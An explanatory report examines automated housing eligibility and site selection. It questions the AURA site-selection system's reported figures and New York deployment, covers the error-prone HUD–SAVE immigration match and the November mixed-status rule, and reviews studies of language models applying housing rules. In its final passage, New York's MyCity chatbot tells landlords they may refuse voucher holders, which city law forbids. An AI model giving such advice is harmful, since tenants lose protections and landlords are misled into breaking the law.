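Raising the value from 10 to 50 cuts the share of non-compliant sites from 5.7% to 2.2% and lowers the objective measure by only about 1%. The developers considered 50 too restrictive and describe 10 as a balance between compliance and strong performance on the objectives, but an agency that must reject any project below a threshold would probably prefer 50.

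### The comparison with experts and other methods

The main experiment covered 47,392 parcels in eight cities, from 12,847 in New York to 1,650 in San Diego. The developers trained AURA on 70% of the parcels in each city and kept the rest for validation and testing. They compared it with six alternatives, including the sites housing authorities had chosen for 127 projects.

| Method | Sites that comply | Objective measure |
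|---|---|---|
| AURA | 94.3% | 0.715 |
| Reinforcement learning with one fixed set of weights | 91.3% | 0.667 |
| Two evolutionary search methods | 76.4% and 79.1% | 0.614 and 0.628 |
| Past expert selections | 87.2% | 0.521 |
| Random choice among feasible sites | 100% | 0.342 |
| Search for the cheapest sites | 98.6% | 0.189 |

AURA appears to beat the experts on both measures, but the experts' 87.2% is surprisingly low given that all 127 of their projects were completed and had presumably received the necessary approvals. A completed project can fail a check against the database because officials granted an exception, because the rule changed later or because the database is wrong. The experts' score may therefore reflect a difference between the encoded rules and the ones officials applied, and it does not show that the experts broke the law in about one project out of eight.

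Random choice among feasible sites met the constraints 100% of the time because the developers had already tested the parcels and drew only from those that passed. If they had applied the same test to AURA's proposals and dropped the failures, all the remaining sites would have met the constraints too.

When AURA's developers replaced its compliance component with a filter applied afterwards, compliance fell to 78.4%, and they concluded that filtering is not enough. But a filter that tests all 127 constraints cannot leave more than a fifth of the sites in violation of them. Either the filter was less strict than the final test, or the developers counted the sites before filtering them. AURA's own compliance check raises a similar problem. It supposedly rejects a site at the first violation, so if it were accurate, no site that passed it would fail the final test.

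AURA's 37% advantage over the experts on the objective measure is hard to rely on, because the developers' labels conflict with their numbers and one or the other must be wrong. They measure social equity with the Gini coefficient, on which 0 is perfect equality and 1 is perfect inequality. AURA scores 0.81, the highest of any method, while random choice scores 0.54. By the developers' definition, AURA distributes sites less evenly than every alternative, yet they present its result as the best. For New York, the option they recommend to cost-conscious authorities costs $398 million and has an accessibility score of 48. The option they recommend for accessibility scores 93 and costs $201 million, so it is also the better choice for an authority that wants to save money.

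A housing programme needs a set of sites, so even if the 94.3% compliance rate is accurate for single sites, many portfolios could contain errors. AURA's New York portfolio has 25 sites. If errors are independent, the chance that all 25 comply is 0.943^25, or about 23%, and the average portfolio contains one or two noncompliant sites. At 97.8% per site, the chance rises to about 57%. But errors may not be independent. One missed zoning amendment could invalidate five sites in the same district and leave the other 20 unaffected. Such clustering would make fully compliant portfolios more common, but a portfolio with any errors would tend to have several.

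### Where the other 5.7% comes from

The developers attribute 43% of the failures to ambiguous language, such as "adequate" parking or "reasonable" setbacks from the street. Another 32% come from recent rule changes, which take two to four weeks to reach the database. The remaining 25% are edge cases, such as a parcel that lies in two zoning districts. For 1,000 proposed sites, that would be about 25 failures from ambiguity, 18 from rule changes and 14 from edge cases.

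This breakdown is hard to reconcile with the developers' definition of compliance, which requires a site to satisfy all 127 encoded constraints. A check against encoded rules cannot detect a rule that is missing from the database or predict whether a zoning official will find 30 parking spaces adequate. Someone would have to compare the sites with current law to find such failures, and the 94.3% would then depend on how thorough the comparison was. Without that comparison, these failures would be in addition to the 5.7%, and the true compliance rate would be lower than 94.3%.

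Some of the failures were probably violations that the program accepted because the rest of the site scored well, a cause that the breakdown omits. Raising the penalty weight from 10 to 50 removed more than half of the failures. A heavier penalty might steer the program away from borderline parcels, but it cannot make the program apply a rule that nobody has entered.

Tax-credit rules change often enough to matter for site selection. Minnesota Housing, the state's allocating agency, amended its 2024–2025 and 2026–2027 plans together. In New York, HPD's *Notice of Public Hearing on Revised 2026 Qualified Allocation Plan* (2026) announced revisions to both the thresholds and the scoring, with a hearing on March 2, six weeks before the April 13 application deadline. A four-week delay in updating the database could take up more than half of that time.

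AURA's developers propose that lawyers check the final selection. They estimate that this would cut expert work on the New York portfolio from 2,150 hours to 280, or from 86 hours per site to about 11, and still ensure 100% compliance. The saving may be realistic for routine screening, but compliance would be complete only if the lawyers found every remaining error in about 11 hours per site.

Lawyers who see only the final selection would not notice a lawful site that AURA had wrongly rejected. None of the developers' six performance measures counts such wrongful flags. In New York, AURA flagged four expert-chosen sites in Red Hook and Far Rockaway for being in flood zones and having poor transit access. Both may be good reasons to build elsewhere, but transit access is not one of HPD's thresholds, and a site inside the city's Downtown Far Rockaway redevelopment area would earn three points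 under the 2026 plan.

### Qualified census tracts are not a requirement

AURA's developers list qualified census tracts among the system's "hard regulatory constraints", but a building outside such a tract can still receive tax credits. A system that required sites to be in one would therefore reject lawful sites. HUD may designate a tract if at least half of its households have incomes below 60% of the area median, or if its poverty rate is at least 25%. Under the statute's text on govinfo, a new building in a qualified tract has an eligible basis (the cost from which the agency calculates the credit) of 130% of the usual amount.

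At the 9% rate, a building with $1 million in qualifying costs normally earns $90,000 a year in tax credits. In a qualified census tract, the credit is calculated on $1.3 million, which raises it to $117,000. However, the agency may not award more than the project needs to be financially feasible. If $100,000 a year is enough, the project gets $100,000, an increase of 11%. One of AURA's sample explanations for planners lists the benefit of a tract as "+30% LIHTC allocation", but 30% is the maximum increase.

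In New York City, being in a qualified census tract often gives a project even less of an advantage. The law also gives the boost to projects in "difficult development areas", where building is expensive relative to local incomes, and HPD has designated all five boroughs as one for 9% credits. Every project competing for those credits can get the boost, so a qualified census tract adds only the one point in the ranking. To get the boost with 4% credits, a project must still be in an area that HUD itself has designated.

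Tract status also changes. Maryland DHCD's *2026 IRS Section 42(d)(5)(B) Qualified Census Tracts* reproduces a list that took effect on January 1, 2026. A program still using the previous list could show a developer a boost that no longer applies, or miss one that now does.

The developers' New York results are also inconsistent on this point. They say AURA found 23% more qualifying sites than the experts, but its 18 sites are 29% more than the experts' 14. If 18 of the 25 sites are in qualified census tracts, 72% of the portfolio is in areas that are poor by federal definition. Elsewhere the developers say 38% of sites are in low-income tracts, and cite this as evidence that AURA avoids concentrating subsidised housing in poor neighbourhoods. The 72% and 38% figures could both be right only if the developers' definition of a low-income tract is much narrower than the federal one.

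### The reported deployment in New York

According to its developers, the New York City Housing Authority (NYCHA), which runs the city's public housing, began using AURA for a $4.2 billion programme of 15,000 new homes on 25 sites. The developers report that all the sites AURA recommended complied with tax-credit rules, compared with 89% of the experts' initial proposals. They also report that AURA cut site selection from 18 months to 72 hours, but the 18 months included site visits and community meetings, while the 72 hours are computing time.

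The dates are a more serious problem. The manuscript is dated February 3, 2026, and places AURA's recommendations in the same month. Selected sites were supposed to go through 60 days of public comment before final approval, so even if comment opened on February 1, it would have run until April 2. Yet the manuscript reports that eight of the 25 sites already had planning approval, and the developers write that three sites were removed after local opposition during the comment stage and two others were added.

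City planning procedures make the account even less plausible. The City of New York's *Mamdani Administration Begins First Ever Expedited Review* (2026) announced a procedure that shortens public land-use review from seven months to 90 days. The first project to use it, with about 84 homes in the Bronx, entered review in February. Some private sites need no such review because the building already fits the zoning, so a quick approval is possible in principle, but a quick approval would not explain how a 60-day comment period had already ended.

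The claim of full tax-credit compliance is also premature. HPD, not NYCHA, awards the city's credits, and its revised plan for 2026 is dated February 23, so nobody could have tested a site against the final thresholds on February 3. Many of those thresholds concern the developer's finances, ownership and past conduct, which an analysis of parcels cannot establish.

Searches for the deployment in the city's housing publications turned up no confirmation. NYCHA's *Operating Plan Narrative* sets out a $5.6 billion budget for 2026 and a strategy that relies mainly on converting existing public housing to pay for repairs. A construction programme of $4.2 billion would equal three quarters of that budget. In July, City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Turns Underused East Village NYPD Parking Lot into 131* (2026) described a site for about 131 homes as the first city land designation of the new administration.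 AURA's 25 sites would average 600 homes each. (The East Village building will be called the Aurea, but nothing connects it with the software.)

NYCHA could have run a small internal trial without announcing it, but the approvals and public comments would have left public records. By the developers' own dates, the comment period could not have ended before they described its results.

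## What goes wrong when eligibility is checked by matching government databases?

A database match can flag an eligible tenant merely because of a misspelt surname. In January 2026, HUD announced the results of its first match of all its voucher, public housing and project-based tenants against federal citizenship and immigration data, and gave housing authorities 30 days to act. Associations of housing authorities soon replied that the lists included citizens and eligible immigrants whose documents were in order.

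### How a tenant gets onto the list

Authorities report each household to HUD on form HUD-50058. The form has a code for each family member's citizenship status and a space for an immigrant's A-number, a registration number from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). For the match, HUD sent SAVE each tenant's name, date of birth, Social Security number and any A-number from these records. SAVE searched other federal databases and returned an "initial verification" response, which normally takes seconds.

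HUD put the results into a new part of EIV, the EIV-SAVE Tenant Matching Report. According to HUD's May question-and-answer document, *EIV-SAVE Tenant Matching Report for Public Housing Agencies* (2026), the report lists tenants if SAVE's response suggests possible ineligibility or if SAVE needs more information. It omits people whom the authority already records as ineligible noncitizens. Each entry shows the authority's citizenship code and SAVE's response, so staff can see the disagreement but not its cause.

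HUD used only the initial response for everyone on the list. An authority that runs its own query can also ask US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for "additional verification", in which a member of staff researches the person's status. An authority may therefore hold an older but more complete answer than HUD's. HUD's newer response can be the better one if the tenant's status has changed since the authority last checked.

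Most citizens had probably never been through SAVE before. Under the regulations in force in early December 2026, the only applicants authorities must check in SAVE are noncitizens under 62 who claim an eligible status when they apply. Citizens sign a declaration, and the authority can choose whether to ask for proof. SAVE began checking citizenship on a large scale only recently. The American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, traces the change to a March 2025 executive order on elections, after which USCIS began rebuilding the service to help verify citizenship.

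A hypothetical tenant, born in Ohio, changed her surname when she married and told the housing authority but not the Social Security Administration (SSA). The authority has her signed declaration and correctly codes her as a citizen. HUD sends SAVE her married name, and SAVE finds no matching SSA record. She appears on the list even though she was eligible throughout and every step worked as designed.

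### What each response means

Four kinds of response say little or nothing about whether the tenant is eligible.

| SAVE response | What happened | What the authority should do |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Found with SSA | SAVE could not find a Social Security record for the details it received | Check the name, date of birth and number, then correct any error |
| Immigration Enumerator Required | SAVE could not finish without a number from an immigration document | Supply the number, or check whether the file already confirms citizenship |
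| Institute Additional Verification | SAVE could not find the records electronically, the data conflict, or the status needs closer examination | Confirm that the file holds proper verification, and ask USCIS to research the case if it needs more |
| Null, or Unable to Process | A technical problem interrupted the match | Check the details and run the query again |

HUD tells authorities that none of these is evidence of ineligibility. USCIS also forbids agencies from denying a benefit while they still have a SAVE prompt to resubmit the case or complete additional verification.

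A typing error can produce the response "No Record Found with SSA," which sounds as if the person has no valid Social Security number. Some authorities reported getting it for tenants whose Social Security cards they had on file.

The format of an A-number can also cause trouble. On form HUD-50058, staff must leave out the letter A and add leading zeros to bring a short number up to nine digits, so A1234567 becomes 001234567. Owners of buildings with project-based assistance use form HUD-50059, where HUD's example, A123456789, keeps the letter. A company that manages both kinds of housing has to enter the same tenant's number in two ways.

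A tenant whose initial check returns "Institute Additional Verification" might be a refugee whose records are hard to find, or someone whose permission to stay has ended. The initial check cannot distinguish between the two, so USCIS continues the case by hand.

Other responses do identify an immigration status, but lawful status doesn't always make someone eligible for housing aid. NHLP explains that refugees are eligible, for example, but not people with Temporary Protected Status, which lets them stay because of dangerous conditions in their home country. Authorities can use SAVE's "class of admission" codes to distinguish such cases, but HUD's report omits the codes.

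The list can also include people whose status doesn't affect the family's eligibility. Live-in aides and foster children belong to the household but not to the assisted family, so the authority leaves their citizenship code blank, and HUD's report labels them "Unknown Status".

HUD says an authority cannot use the listed response to find someone ineligible. The authority must run its own query and examine the family's documents. If SAVE does not confirm an eligible status, the authority must ask USCIS within ten days for a further check, and the family can appeal before it loses aid.

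SAVE can also wrongly confirm that a person has lawful status. DHS's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2012) tested its confirmations for people whom courts had ordered deported but who were still in the country, and found this error in 12% of the sampled cases. The main database behind SAVE usually kept the old status until the person left, which could take years. The sample covered only people with deportation orders, so it doesn't support the inspector general's claim that SAVE made this mistake in nearly one in eight of all queries. The finding is also 14 years old. But it shows how a match can miss a violation, because SAVE returns only what its source databases hold.

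### The January figures

In *‘Cleaning House’*, its January 23 announcement, HUD reported that an audit with DHS had found nearly 200,000 tenants "requiring eligibility verification", nearly 25,000 dead tenants and nearly 6,000 "ineligible non-American tenants".

HUD did not explain whether the same person could appear in more than one of these figures. The 6,000 may well be part of the 200,000, since the matching report combines people who may be ineligible with people about whom SAVE needs more information. They could also be a separate group whose cases HUD considered settled. The total is about 231,000 people if the three groups don't overlap, or 200,000 if the two smaller groups fall entirely within the largest.

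In either case, the 200,000 tenants needed checking but are not known to have broken the rules. They are fewer than 4% of tenants, since voucher households alone contain more than 5 million people. The 6,000 are about 0.1% of tenants.

HUD's description of that smallest group also became more definite over a few weeks. In its December 2025 financial report, HUD wrote that thousands of ineligible noncitizens were "potentially" receiving aid, according to a letter to the department from Republican senator Grassley (2026). By late January, HUD said it had "discovered" nearly 6,000 of them. If that number came from the initial responses, HUD's own guidance would require further checks before an authority could treat any of these people as ineligible. Grassley asked HUD how many ineligible noncitizens had received aid since January 2021 and how much money they received.

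### Thirty days, then nine months

HUD was more careful in its letter to housing authorities than in its press release. HUD's *PHA Letter on EIV Report* notes that inclusion in the report "does not automatically mean" that someone is ineligible. It also threatens sanctions, including reduced funding, against authorities that fail to use the report properly. Housing authorities had 30 days to review the report, confirm that they had documents for each person and start correcting any errors.

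On February 13, three associations of housing authorities asked HUD to withdraw the order. According to passages of their letter quoted by EPIC (2026), a privacy research and advocacy group, some of their members had found that most people on their lists were plainly citizens or eligible immigrants with the right documents. *Housing Industry Groups Ask HUD to Rescind 30-Day Immigration Reverification Directive* (Williams, 2026) reports their statement that the data appeared to have "high levels of inaccuracy". The associations had an interest in avoiding the work, and neither summary of the letter gives a national count of wrongful flags, but their members were comparing the lists with the files.

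The lists were worst at some authorities in Moving to Work, a programme that lets housing authorities depart from standard rules. HUD had asked these authorities to hold back household forms that its old reporting system couldn't accept. It then matched the outdated records still in that system against SAVE. Staff had to recheck people whose documents they had already collected, and HUD later acknowledged that the data for these authorities might be inaccurate.

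The associations also said that asking a listed tenant for more documents could break the regulations, which require a family member to submit evidence of eligible status only once while continuously receiving aid (Gurjal, 2026, *NAHRO, PHADA, and the MTW Collaborative Send Letter to HUD*). A wrongful flag could therefore lead an authority to violate the regulations.

HUD soon softened the deadline, clarifying in an email that authorities had to start corrections by February 21 but could finish them later. NAHRO's *HUD Sends Update on EIV-SAVE Report* notes that the email gave the year as 2025, presumably by mistake. CLPHA, an association of large housing authorities, recommended putting accuracy ahead of speed. Its *Guidance Regarding EIV-SAVE Mandate and Corrective Actions for PHAs* (2026) advised members not to act against a tenant without evidence beyond the EIV-SAVE report.

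In May, HUD refreshed the list, removing some people and adding others, and published its questions and answers. It also required each authority to attest that it had reviewed the list and made or begun the necessary corrections. The deadline was August 3, according to PHADA's *HUD Establishes August 3 Deadline for EIV SAVE Review and Attestation*.

HUD refreshes the list by hand, so if an authority corrects a tenant's date of birth, the tenant stays on the list until the next refresh. Anyone who measured an authority's progress by counting the remaining names would count resolved cases as open.

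HUD required authorities to keep records and attest, but not to send in the results of their reviews. An authority could give the same attestation whether 10 or 90 of its 100 flags were right, so HUD has no obvious way to calculate how often the match was right. Searches turned up no national tally. HUD's inspector general is auditing eligibility checks at three authorities, which may eventually give a partial answer.

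Private owners with project-based contracts had a different timetable. In its January announcement, HUD told them to review their report within 30 days, but it did not release one for them until May 21. That report came from another HUD database and had clearer instructions. In an email reproduced by the housing trade group CARH (2026), HUD predicted that owners could resolve many discrepancies by correcting data-entry errors. It told them not to deny or end aid because of a discrepancy that still needed action. Many contracts had five listed tenants or fewer.

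At some point owners lost access to this report. HUD restored access on October 19 and told the affected properties to complete their reviews, according to PHADA's *HUD Reopens Multifamily Housing EIV-SAVE Tenant Matching Report*. HUD had announced the check as a 30-day task, but it was still unfinished almost nine months later.

### The case for matching

HUD has good reason to compare its records with other federal data, because local staff verify most tenants' status at admission and some facts change afterwards. When a tenant dies, for example, a relative or landlord may not report it promptly. A computer can compare millions of files, leaving staff to examine only the differences.

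HUD's controls over payments were also weak. It had not produced the legally required estimate of improper payments in its two largest rental programmes since 2016, according to NTD's *HUD Report Finds Nearly $6 Billion in Erroneous Payments for Fiscal 2024* (2025). For fiscal year 2024, HUD analysed records covering all of its tenants (more than 4 million) and nearly $50 billion in payments, and found $5.8 billion in potential errors.

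About $5.2 billion of that, or 90%, went to payees with inactive registrations in SAM.gov, the federal register of organisations that do business with the government. That is a lapse in financial control, but a payee's inactive registration does not show that the tenants failed to qualify.

The payments for dead tenants are more direct evidence.

| Programme | Dead tenants | Payments | Average per tenant |
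|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-based rental assistance (vouchers) | 8,196 | $69.3 million | $8,455 |
| Project-based rental assistance | 21,159 | $7.7 million | $364 |

A voucher costs roughly $1,200 a month, so the average in the first row is about seven months of aid. An authority that learned of a death within weeks could have avoided paying most of that. The average in the second row is less than two weeks of aid, which looks more like ordinary delay in processing a death than long-running abuse, although a few cases could have lasted much longer. The $77 million total would pay for about 5,300 vouchers for a year, so saving even half of it would help families on waiting lists.

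The counts of dead tenants vary. The two rows add up to 29,355, Grassley gives more than 30,000, and HUD's January figure was nearly 25,000. The counts may differ because the matches were run on different dates, and each match reflects only the records as they stood that day.

A death match needs follow-up as well. If a tenant dies and her husband stays in the apartment, he may still qualify, although the authority has to correct the household's record and probably the rent. An incorrect death record can also put a living tenant on the list. Staff can usually find out whether someone is alive with a visit or a phone call, while checking an immigration status may take weeks of research at another agency.

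Critics accepted that the records had problems but objected to how HUD described them. The president of the National Low Income Housing Coalition called it unfair to burden local housing providers because of "data lag and inconsistency in the government's own systems", according to the group's *Memo to Members*. HUD responds that scarce aid should go to eligible families first. The two positions are compatible if HUD uses matches only to select files for review and a person reads each file before making a finding.

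### Where the 1% error rate comes from

In February 2026, HUD proposed to require verification of everyone in an assisted household. In its analysis of the proposal, HUD gave SAVE's error rate as 1%, and EPIC says the sentence with that figure is the only one on the system's accuracy.

The 1% error rate comes from GAO's 2017 study *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits*. USCIS told GAO that its status verifiers, the staff who research cases by hand during additional verification, reported a person's status correctly 99% of the time. HUD left out that step when it made its list, so the 1% rate does not apply to the automated responses in HUD's report.

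GAO also found that agencies often skipped the more accurate step, additional verification. Between 2012 and 2016, SAVE prompted them to do it about 14 million times, and they did not complete it nearly 60% of the time. *Time to Reboot the DHS SAVE System*, by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), puts the number of incomplete checks at about 8.5 million. It adds that 14% of agencies never completed the step and 57% skipped it at least half the time. GAO found that only 4 of 40 monitored agencies had improved.

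These figures do not mean that 60% of decisions were wrong. An agency that skips the check might refuse an eligible person or approve an ineligible one, or the applicant might give up. The data are also a decade old and include many agencies outside housing, such as those that issue driving licences. But an error rate for completed checks doesn't cover the decisions staff make without completing them.

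The 1% also doesn't cover citizenship checks of the kind SAVE now performs. Newer evidence on these checks comes mostly from voter rolls. EPIC cites February 2026 reporting by ProPublica and the Texas Tribune on Texas counties that used SAVE to look for noncitizens among their voters. In Denton County, the error rate was at least 14%. In Erath County, 66% of the people SAVE flagged turned out to be citizens, and in Duval County all of them did. In St. Louis and Boone County, Missouri, more than half were citizens.

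EPIC opposed the rule, and it gives percentages without the number of voters they are based on, so Duval County's 100% could be a handful of people. The figures are also for voters rather than tenants. Still, they are a closer guide to HUD's match than the 1% figure, because the counties, like HUD, were checking people who had mostly declared themselves citizens. An internal DHS privacy analysis, which came out in a lawsuit over SAVE, also described "shortfalls in data accuracy".

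EPIC also argues that the match was illegal. The Privacy Act requires agencies making this kind of comparison to have a written agreement that includes a procedure for verifying the results, but EPIC found no current public agreement between HUD and DHS.

### How a 1% error rate can make most flags wrong

An error rate of 1% could mean that the system wrongly flags one eligible person in a hundred. The 66% is the share of flagged people who were eligible. A system can have both figures because they are shares of different groups.

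In an invented example, HUD checks 4 million tenants, of whom 20,000 (0.5%) are ineligible. The match flags all 20,000, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 3,980,000 eligible tenants, or 39,800 people. About two thirds of the 59,800 flags are therefore wrong.

The result depends heavily on the rate of wrongful flags.

| Eligible tenants wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | All flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
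|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39,800 | 59,800 | 67% |
| 0.5% | 19,900 | 39,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 3,980 | 23,980 | 17% |

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many tenants are ineligible. If there were only 6,000, the number in HUD's announcement, wrongly flagging 1% of eligible tenants would make 87% of all flags wrong.

Suppose staff skip the follow-up on 60% of the 59,800 flags in the first row, about as often as the agencies in GAO's study. If they treat the unchecked flags as findings of ineligibility, 23,880 eligible people lose their aid, and if they ignore them, 12,000 ineligible people keep theirs. Staff can avoid both outcomes only by completing the check, which takes far longer per case than the few seconds SAVE takes to give an initial response.

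### The November rule and the lawsuits

Under the rules in force in early December 2026, a "mixed-status" family, which has both eligible and ineligible members, can live together in assisted housing and receive reduced aid. Members can state that they don't claim an eligible status, which HUD calls "do not contend". They then get no aid and don't have to prove anything. Mixed-status families have had this arrangement since 1995, according to CBS News' *Public housing residents must prove immigration status under new HUD rule* (2026).

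On November 12, HUD published a final rule that ends it. Everyone who applies for or receives aid in the covered programmes must verify their citizenship or eligible status, whatever their age. Reduced aid becomes temporary, while verification is pending. According to the official abstract, reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Housing and Community Development Act of 1980* (2026), HUD's purpose is to align more closely with Section 214, the 1980 law on immigration status in housing programmes.

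HUD Secretary Scott Turner has called mixed-status households a "roommate loophole" that lets ineligible people benefit from taxpayers' money. HUD estimates that $167 million to $218 million in yearly aid could go instead to waiting-list households whose members are all eligible, as The Dispute Index's *HUD mixed-status housing rule* (2026) reports.

That money would help fewer households than it does now, as HUD acknowledged in its analysis of the proposal. Suppose full aid is $1,200 a month. A family of four with three eligible members gets $900, so the $3,600 that supports four such families would support only three families at the full rate.

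Four lawsuits challenge the rule. Three Los Angeles County residents and two tenant organisations filed the first in California and asked the court to postpone the rule while the case proceeds, according to Rahman (2026) in *Trump sued over rule that could separate US citizens from parents*. The other three are in Massachusetts. Tenant groups brought one, 22 attorneys general and Pennsylvania's governor brought another, and cities, counties and housing authorities brought the third.

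The main legal question is whether reduced, or prorated, aid under Section 214 is only temporary. The law provides for it when at least one family member has established eligibility and others have not. HUD reads this as covering only the period before verification is complete. The states rely on a provision that Congress added later. It lets an authority cut off a family for at least 24 months for knowingly housing an ineligible person, but makes an exception if the family's aid already took that person's ineligibility into account. The exception would have little purpose if reduced aid were always temporary, which makes the states' reading plausible. HUD replies that proration does not make it lawful for a person without verified status to receive the subsidy.

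In City and County of San Francisco's *Complaint* (2026), local governments and housing authorities estimate that at least 15,500 families would lose their aid. They also object that the rule extends "error-prone" verification to noncitizens aged 62 or over, who until now have needed only a signed declaration and proof of age. Smith (2026) reports in *Lawsuits pile up over HUD mixed-status rule* that the Massachusetts plaintiffs call the rule "arbitrary and capricious", a legal standard that lets a court set aside a decision the agency has not reasonably explained.

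The rule would also raise the cost of a matching error. Suppose a family of four citizens receives $1,200 a month, and the authority cannot verify one of them because of a faulty record. Under the old rules, the family would lose at most about a quarter of its aid, or $300. Under the new rule, it could eventually lose all $1,200 unless it corrects the record or that person moves out.

The rule is due to take effect on December 14. At a hearing in Boston on December 7, Judge Brian Murphy considered the tenants' request to pause it. He had not ruled when Daniel (2026) reported on the hearing the next day in *US judge weighs push for pause in new HUD policy on eligibility*. Until the rule takes effect, mixed-status families keep their reduced aid, and members who receive no aid can keep their status private. HUD wrote its May instructions for the old regulations, so authorities will need new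 instructions if the judge lets the rule proceed.

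## How reliably do language models apply housing rules?

A language model, unlike a rule engine, can work from the text of a rule as the authority published it. This is attractive where rules change often or differ between offices, because staff can replace a page of text instead of reprogramming software. Most of the evidence on how accurately language models apply rules comes from related fields, such as legal aid, food aid and unemployment insurance. Little comes from voucher or tax-credit decisions.

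### From rule text to recommendation

In the simplest arrangement, a program puts instructions, the full text of the rules and the facts of the case into one prompt. The model returns a recommendation with reasons. The program may require a fixed format, such as "eligible", "ineligible" or a question for the applicant.

This works when the rules are short. For longer rules, many systems store the texts in a library and fetch a few passages for each case, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The program described in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) splits 13 legal documents, mostly Canadian, into 847 passages of up to 800 characters. It converts each passage and each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. An exception that appears a page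 after its rule ends up in a different passage, so a search can return one without the other.

A model with access to a library may not use it to decide each case. In this system, every case gets the same short summary of the law, which the model wrote once from the three passages closest to the query "what are the key points of this document?" If a text fails, the program then searches for passages that resemble it and lists them as sources. These passages played no part in the score, though a reviewer would naturally assume they were its basis. The system sorted all 15 test texts correctly, but that result therefore doesn't show whether its retrieval helps.

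### The Missouri intake study

*Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes a pilot, partly funded by HUD, in which four legal-aid programmes in Missouri tried the simple arrangement on tenants who wanted a free lawyer. Tenants spent about five minutes answering questions on a phone before joining a telephone queue that could last for hours. The questions screened them for legal help with a housing problem, not for housing itself.

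Ordinary Python code checked the formal criteria (the tenant's location and the requirements of a federal legal-aid statute). The model, GPT-4-turbo, received each programme's own priorities as plain text, just as staff had written them. These priorities differed considerably; for example, only one programme took disputes over security deposits, and two gave priority to discrimination cases. Each of the model's replies had to be either a decision on whether the tenant qualified or a follow-up question, with a limit of ten questions.

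To measure accuracy, the researchers used ChatGPT to draft 16 tenants' stories, reworded them, and decided by hand what the right first reply would be under three programmes' rules. (The fourth programme accepted all landlord-tenant disputes.) This gave 48 cases. The right reply was to accept the tenant in 18, refuse in 25 and ask a question in 5. Eight models answered all 48.

The F1 score in the table combines two measures for each kind of reply: the share of those replies that are correct, and the share of the cases needing that reply that get it. A perfect score is 1.

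| Model | F1 score | Eligible cases accepted | Ineligible cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.82 | 89% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.69 | 83% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 94% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 83% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 | 100% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.59 | 100% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.56 | 94% | 28% |

The models seldom turned away someone who qualified. Among the 384 replies, the researchers counted 3 wrongful refusals, 49 wrongful acceptances and 83 unnecessary questions. But the eight models together refused only 88 of the 200 ineligible cases they received. The researchers had written the prompt to avoid wrongful refusals, which is sensible when a mistaken "yes" leads to just one phone call, but a housing authority could not give out vouchers on that basis.

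GPT-4-turbo probably led because the researchers had refined the prompt on it, as they point out. Its score also varied with how a programme had written its rules. It reached 0.94 with Eastern Missouri's long and detailed text, but only 0.69 with Mid-Missouri's list of 12 grounds for taking a case. However, each programme had only 16 cases, so a few answers account for that gap.

Nine of GPT-4-turbo's 48 answers differed from the researchers'. In two, the researchers were wrong because they had overlooked that a Kansas City tenant merely at risk of eviction qualifies. In a third, the rules were ambiguous. The other six were the model's mistakes. In one, it did not apply Mid-Missouri's rule of taking deposit disputes only above $300, and in another it did not link a support animal to disability discrimination.

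A supervising attorney also read 11 complete conversations, judging the outcome correct in eight and finding that the model had missed a useful question in seven. The attorney still gave the tool full marks for satisfaction, so an expert's satisfaction is evidently not a measure of accuracy.

The tool's output was suitably tentative. A tenant would see "you probably qualify", a warning that the AI could be wrong, and a phone number for the full intake, where staff would make the decision.

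### Ranking households for homelessness services

The Missouri model had written criteria to apply, but Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested models that had hardly any. Two models compared pairs of households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis, using questionnaires the households had answered between 2021 and 2024. For each pair, the model chose which household should get transitional housing, a scarce and intensive form of help. The researchers calculated a complete ranking from thousands of these choices, and ran the whole process twice with each model.

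They compared the rankings with the VI-SPDAT, a points system for assessing vulnerability that more than a thousand North American communities have used. In the table, 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means they tend to run in opposite directions. The last two columns show the results of both runs.

| Households | Llama with itself | DeepSeek with itself | Llama with VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT |
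|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

So a family near the top of Llama's first list could be almost anywhere on its second. Each run used a random sample of about 40% of the possible pairs, which may have added some noise. But that still meant about 21,000 comparisons for the single adults alone, so sampling is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

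A language model may disagree with the VI-SPDAT without being wrong, because critics have found that points system biased and too simple. The VI-SPDAT also predicted caseworkers' decisions poorly, scoring 0.69 for single adults and barely above chance for families and young people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did no better overall. A ranking that changes when someone runs the model again is harder to defend, whatever one thinks of the points system.

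To keep the questionnaires confidential, the researchers ran the models on their own computers, which limited them to two small ones, Llama 3 8B and an early DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. In a separate test on ten published pairs of households, they could use eight mostly larger models, including GPT-4. Each model usually made the same choice when shown the same pair again, but its choices across pairs followed no consistent principle unless the prompt included a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again. Given only that prediction, GPT-3.5 nearly always favoured the household at higher risk, while the other models favoured the one at lower risk. Two agencies with different vendors could therefore have prioritised households in opposite ways without either having decided to.

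The prompt instructed the models to consider need and available resources but did not include the VI-SPDAT's scoring rules. The study therefore shows how models decide when the criteria are incomplete, but it cannot show how well they would apply the scoring rules if they had them.

### What MyCity told landlords

New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in October 2023, used a language model to answer questions from business owners, including landlords. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told landlords they did not need to accept tenants with housing vouchers. But city law prohibits landlords from rejecting tenants because of the source of their income, including housing vouchers, with a narrow exception for some small buildings where the owner or the owner's family lives.

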